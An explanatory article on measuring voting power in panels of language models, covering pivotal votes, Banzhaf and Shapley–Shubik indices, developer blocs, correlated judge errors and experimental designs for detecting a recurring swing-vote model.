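### Deciding, changing and persuading

A model is pivotal if switching its vote alone would change the decision. In a group of seven that decides by majority, this happens when the other six split three to three. Whether a model is pivotal depends entirely on the other votes, so a model can be pivotal every time without ever changing its vote. Several models can be pivotal at once. If a motion passes four to three, any of the four could have defeated it by switching its vote.

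Models that change their votes often may not decide the result. In *12 Angry AI Agents*, juries running on Llama-4-Scout changed votes an average of 2.0 times per run under the basic instructions and 6.0 times when prompted to keep an open mind. GPT-4o juries averaged 1.0 at most. Yet eight of the nine Llama juries failed to reach a verdict. Models in NomicLaw also changed their votes often, but that doesn't show that any of them decided the result.

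A model can cause a result by persuading other models, even if its own vote isn't pivotal. Suppose one model persuades the other six to vote yes. The final vote is seven to none, so changing any single vote wouldn't change the result. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), seven models tried to persuade each other in pairs. Weaker models were easier to persuade, but a model's ability had less effect on how well it persuaded others. The most influential model in a discussion may therefore not be the most capable one.

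Discussion can also hide how much the first vote mattered. Batra and colleagues looked at groups of three that began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous. On 73% to 83% of the questions, the group settled on the initial majority's answer.

### Two measures of voting power

Power indices measure how often a voter would be pivotal across all the ways in which a group could divide. The two best-known ones both count swings. As Kurz (2018), in *Importance in Systems with Interval Decisions*, defines it, a swing for a voter is a set S of other voters that loses without that voter and wins with it. For n voters:

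Banzhaf index = number of swings / 2^(n − 1)

Shapley–Shubik index = sum over all swings S of |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

Here |S| is the number of voters in S. The Banzhaf index treats all sets of voters as equally likely, while the Shapley–Shubik index treats all orders in which voters could join as equally likely (*InfluenceNet*, 2025).

With seven equal votes, each voter has 20 swings, because there are 20 ways to choose three of the other six. The Banzhaf index is 20/64, or 0.31. The Shapley–Shubik index is 20 × 3! × 3! / 7!, which is 1/7, or 0.14.

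Both numbers are chances of being pivotal, but they assume different correlations between votes. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) notes that the Banzhaf index assumes uncorrelated votes, with yes and no equally likely. The Shapley–Shubik index fits voters who share the same probability of voting yes on a given motion, with that probability equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Shared leanings make lopsided votes more common, so the chance of being pivotal is lower under Shapley–Shubik (0.14) than under Banzhaf (0.31).

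Real voters seem to fit the second assumption better. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) tested five indices on 499,009 votes from an online platform of Germany's Pirate Party, where members could delegate their votes to others. A version of Shapley–Shubik that allowed for members' habit of approving most proposals was best at predicting who could decide individual votes, and the Banzhaf index was worst. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) also rejected the assumption of random voting, using US and European elections. Language models that lean the same way on most motions would probably violate that assumption too.

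### Three models against three

Suppose a group of seven has three models from developer A, three from developer B and one from developer C. If the A models always vote together and the B models do too, C is pivotal whenever the two blocs differ. The table shows how often that happens, along with some less extreme cases:

| How the other six models vote | Motions on which C is pivotal |
|---|---|
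| Each flips a fair coin | 31% |
| Each votes yes 80% of the time, independently | 8% |
| Two solid blocs, each flipping a fair coin | 50% |
| Two solid blocs that agree on 90% of motions | 10% |
| Two loose blocs, each with a position set by a fair coin | 30% |
| Two loose blocs whose positions match on 90% of motions | 7% |

In the loose blocs, each model follows its bloc's position 90% of the time, independently of the others.

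A model can regularly be the swing vote only if the solid blocs often disagree. C is pivotal on half of the motions when the blocs' votes are unrelated, but on only a tenth when the blocs agree 90% of the time. The case with high agreement is probably more realistic, since models from different developers agree on many questions before they discuss them.

The blocs also have to be very tight for C to gain from them, with members following the common position more than about 91% of the time. With loose blocs, two models from the same developer agree on 82% of motions, and two from different developers agree on 50% if the blocs' positions are unrelated. Despite this large developer gap, C is pivotal slightly less often than if all six models flipped coins.

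If the blocs are solid, a developer's number of seats is a poor measure of its power. Any two of the three developers can form a majority, so C has as much power with one seat as A has with three. The Banzhaf index is 1/2 for each developer and the Shapley–Shubik index is 1/3. But a lone model can also have no power. Kurz gives an example with weights of 5, 4, 3 and 1, in which a proposal needs 7 to pass. The three largest voters have equal power, and the smallest is never pivotal. The same would be true of four solid developer blocs of those sizes on a panel of 13 models.

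When blocs A and B mostly agree, C loses most of its power, but A and B can each keep theirs. If A and B vote yes and C votes no, the A models can reverse the decision by switching together. If C votes yes or no at random with equal probability, A is pivotal on half of the motions, however often it agrees with B. A developer with several seats could therefore decide more votes than a lone model between two blocs.

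*Voting Power of Teams Working Together* (Zwillinger, 2013) extends the Banzhaf index to teams with correlated votes. One use is to calculate how much more united Republicans in the 2013 US Senate would have needed to be to match the Democrats' power to end debate. Researchers could use measured rates of agreement to calculate how much more often one developer's models would need to vote together to match the voting power of another's.

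Existing panels produce few close votes. The three judges that Zubeldia and colleagues used split two to one on 6.5% of verdicts. The two judges in the majority were pivotal in each of those splits, so the average judge was pivotal on about 4% of all verdicts.

Kohli (2026) tested a larger panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven developers judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They split five to four on 116 pairs, so the average judge was pivotal on about 6% of all pairs, compared with 27% for nine coin-flippers choosing between two options. A few three-way splits were also close enough for one vote to matter. A single vote mattered mainly where the panel was unreliable anyway, since on the 116 pairs its majority agreed with the majority of human annotators only 47% of the time.

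### Calculating power from recorded votes

Researchers can calculate a model's power from the votes models actually cast, rather than from assumptions about how they vote. *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis, 2026) does this for groups in which the most common answer wins and a random draw settles ties. Each subset of the group gets a value of 1 if the right answer wins, 1/2 if it ties with one other answer, and 0 if it loses. A model's Banzhaf score is the average change in that value when the model joins a subset of the others.

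With two possible answers, the calculation reduces to a short formula. If R of n models are right and W are wrong:

score of a right model = [(n choose W) + 1] / 2^n

score of a wrong model = −[(n choose R) − 1] / 2^n

Here "n choose W" is the number of ways to pick W models from n. When seven models split four to three for the right answer, each right model scores 36/128, or 0.28, and each wrong one −34/128, or −0.27. When six are right and one is wrong, a right model scores only 0.06. The scores for individual questions are then averaged.

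The method is fast enough for ensembles of 150 classifiers, the largest that Sarpe and colleagues tested with this formula. Seven models have only 128 subsets, so a computer could check them all. For panels of language models, the method's speed is therefore less useful than its ability to handle ties and more than two possible answers.

The algorithms don't require independent votes. If two models always agree, their recorded votes show it. But the calculation gives equal weight to every subset, including those that contain only part of a bloc. It also keeps the other votes fixed when a model leaves, though in a discussion the others might have voted differently without it. So a high score isn't evidence of a swing vote. In the four-to-three example, all four correct models score 0.28, even if three of them form a bloc and only the fourth ever changes sides.

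The scores also require a right answer, which most policy motions don't have. Researchers could treat "yes" as the right answer, but the scores would then measure how much each model helps motions pass, whether or not passing is the better outcome.

### Position in a voting network

*Who's the Impostor?* (Fu, 2025) measured influence in a four-player game. Three players receive the same secret word, and the fourth, the impostor, receives a related one. The players describe their words and then vote on who the impostor is. Across 90,720 games with nine models, a model's position in the network of votes was the best predictor of its influence. More central models scored higher on a measure that Fu calls coalition efficiency, with a correlation of about 0.87. A model's skill at detecting the impostor was less strongly correlated with its results (0.61), and that correlation could be due to chance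 (p = 0.17).

A central position could help a model decide votes, but it could also simply mean that others tend to vote the same way. Gelman, in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, defines a voter's power as

power = P(motion passes, given that the voter says yes) − P(motion passes, given that the voter says no)

If votes are independent, this formula gives the chance that the voter is pivotal, but it can be badly misleading when votes are correlated. For example, if seven models always agree, the formula gives each a power of 1, although none is ever pivotal. Coalition efficiency may have a similar problem, since a model that votes with the others will often be on the winning side without influencing anyone.

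Fu also found that players did worse when they could coordinate with known teammates than when they didn't know their teams. So knowing their teammates doesn't guarantee that models will use their votes well.

### How many voices does a panel have?

Correlated errors make close votes rarer, and they also reduce how much a panel gains from each extra member. The formula that Batra and colleagues used for three agents extends to n voters whose errors have an average correlation of r. It gives the number of independent voters whose averaged answers would be about as accurate:

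effective voices = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between their errors was 0.822 for GPT and Claude, 0.748 for GPT and Gemini, and 0.742 for Claude and Gemini, with a mean of 0.771. At that mean, the three models count as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.771), or about 1.2 independent models. Even an unlimited number of models with the same correlation would count as only about 1.3.

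Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training left the mean correlation almost unchanged, at 0.781. But part of that correlation comes from events that nobody could have predicted. Two forecasters who say 50% every time have perfectly correlated errors, because both are 50 points too high or too low on the same questions. Averaging their forecasts gains nothing, as the formula implies, but the correlation doesn't show that they share a mistaken view. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, which would make three people count as 1.9 to 2.5 voices. Those figures come from earlier research, so some of the difference between people and models may be due to the questions.

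Kohli's comparison with people is fairer because the models and the people answered the same items. The nine model judges had a mean error correlation of 0.391 and were equivalent to 2.18 independent voices, while ten human annotators were equivalent to an estimated 5.8. The human figure may be somewhat too high, since the annotators' own majority defined the right answer.

Using one model per developer doesn't solve the problem. In Kohli's panel, errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers. The three most similar pairs were all models from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the most similar at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each developer, the effective number of judges fell to 1.93.

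The developer difference was larger in *SynthAVE* (2026), where errors correlated at 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to 2.6 independent judges. However, some of these configurations seem to differ only in their prompts, which would raise the correlation within families.

If three models nearly always agree, none of them is pivotal very often, so an effective number of 1.2 doesn't mean that one model decides and the others follow. The formula also describes averages better than votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that even for averages, the formula strictly applies to raw errors only if every judge's errors have the same variance.

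### How to find a recurring swing vote

In a five-to-four decision of the US Supreme Court, all five justices in the majority are pivotal, so a reputation for casting the deciding vote needs testing. *Spatial analysis of U.S. Supreme Court 5-to-4 decisions* (2018) looks for the majority justice who came closest to joining the minority. It maps the justices by how often they vote together. Anthony Kennedy was closest to the centre of the Court in every term from 2009 to 2015 except 2013 and 2015, which fits the common view of him as the swing vote.

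Sandra Day O'Connor had a similar reputation, but the evidence for it is weaker. *Sensitivity of collective outcomes identifies pivotal components* (2019) analysed 909 votes from 1994 to 2005 and calculated how sensitive the Court was to changes in each justice's behaviour. It found no single pivotal voter in the middle, and other justices mattered more than O'Connor's reputation would suggest.

Researchers could start the same way with language models, by counting how often each one is pivotal and identifying which member of a narrow majority usually votes most like the minority. They should then check whether the same model comes first on a new set of motions. With seven equally influential models, the same one would come first both times by chance one time in seven, so a single repetition would be weak evidence.

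The next step would be to change the group. The closest existing test is Kohli's, which removed each of the nine judges in turn. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest effect, raising the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 73.3%. But a test for swing votes should count changed decisions, because accuracy can stay the same even if many decisions change. If removing a judge corrected 50 verdicts and spoiled 50 others, accuracy wouldn't change, even though that judge's vote had decided 100 verdicts.

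Kohli also removed votes without rerunning a discussion, so that test couldn't measure persuasion. *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection* (2025) compares two ways of measuring an agent's effect. One reruns the whole debate without the agent. The other uses less compute and asks the other agents to answer again while ignoring it. The two methods usually gave similar results, but a model may not be able to disregard an argument it has already read, so a full rerun is safer for measuring who influenced whom.

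To test whether one model is the swing vote, replacing it is better than removing it, because the remaining six can tie. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) varied one member of mixed groups and recorded how often the honest agents changed their answers and how many of those changes were harmful. A test for swing votes could use the same design but count changes in the group's decision.

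The researchers would put 100 motions to the group of three A models, three B models and C. They would then repeat the votes with the same seven models, with C replaced, and with one of the A models replaced. The repeat with the same models would show how much the group's decisions vary without any replacement. If 8 decisions changed in that repeat, 10 when an A model was replaced and 25 when C was replaced, C would seem to have unusual influence, provided that several different substitutes gave similar results.

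To find out whether that influence came from C's vote or its arguments, researchers could take the original final votes and switch only C's. If this changed just 6 decisions, C's final vote was rarely decisive, and most of its influence probably came from changing other models' votes during the discussion.
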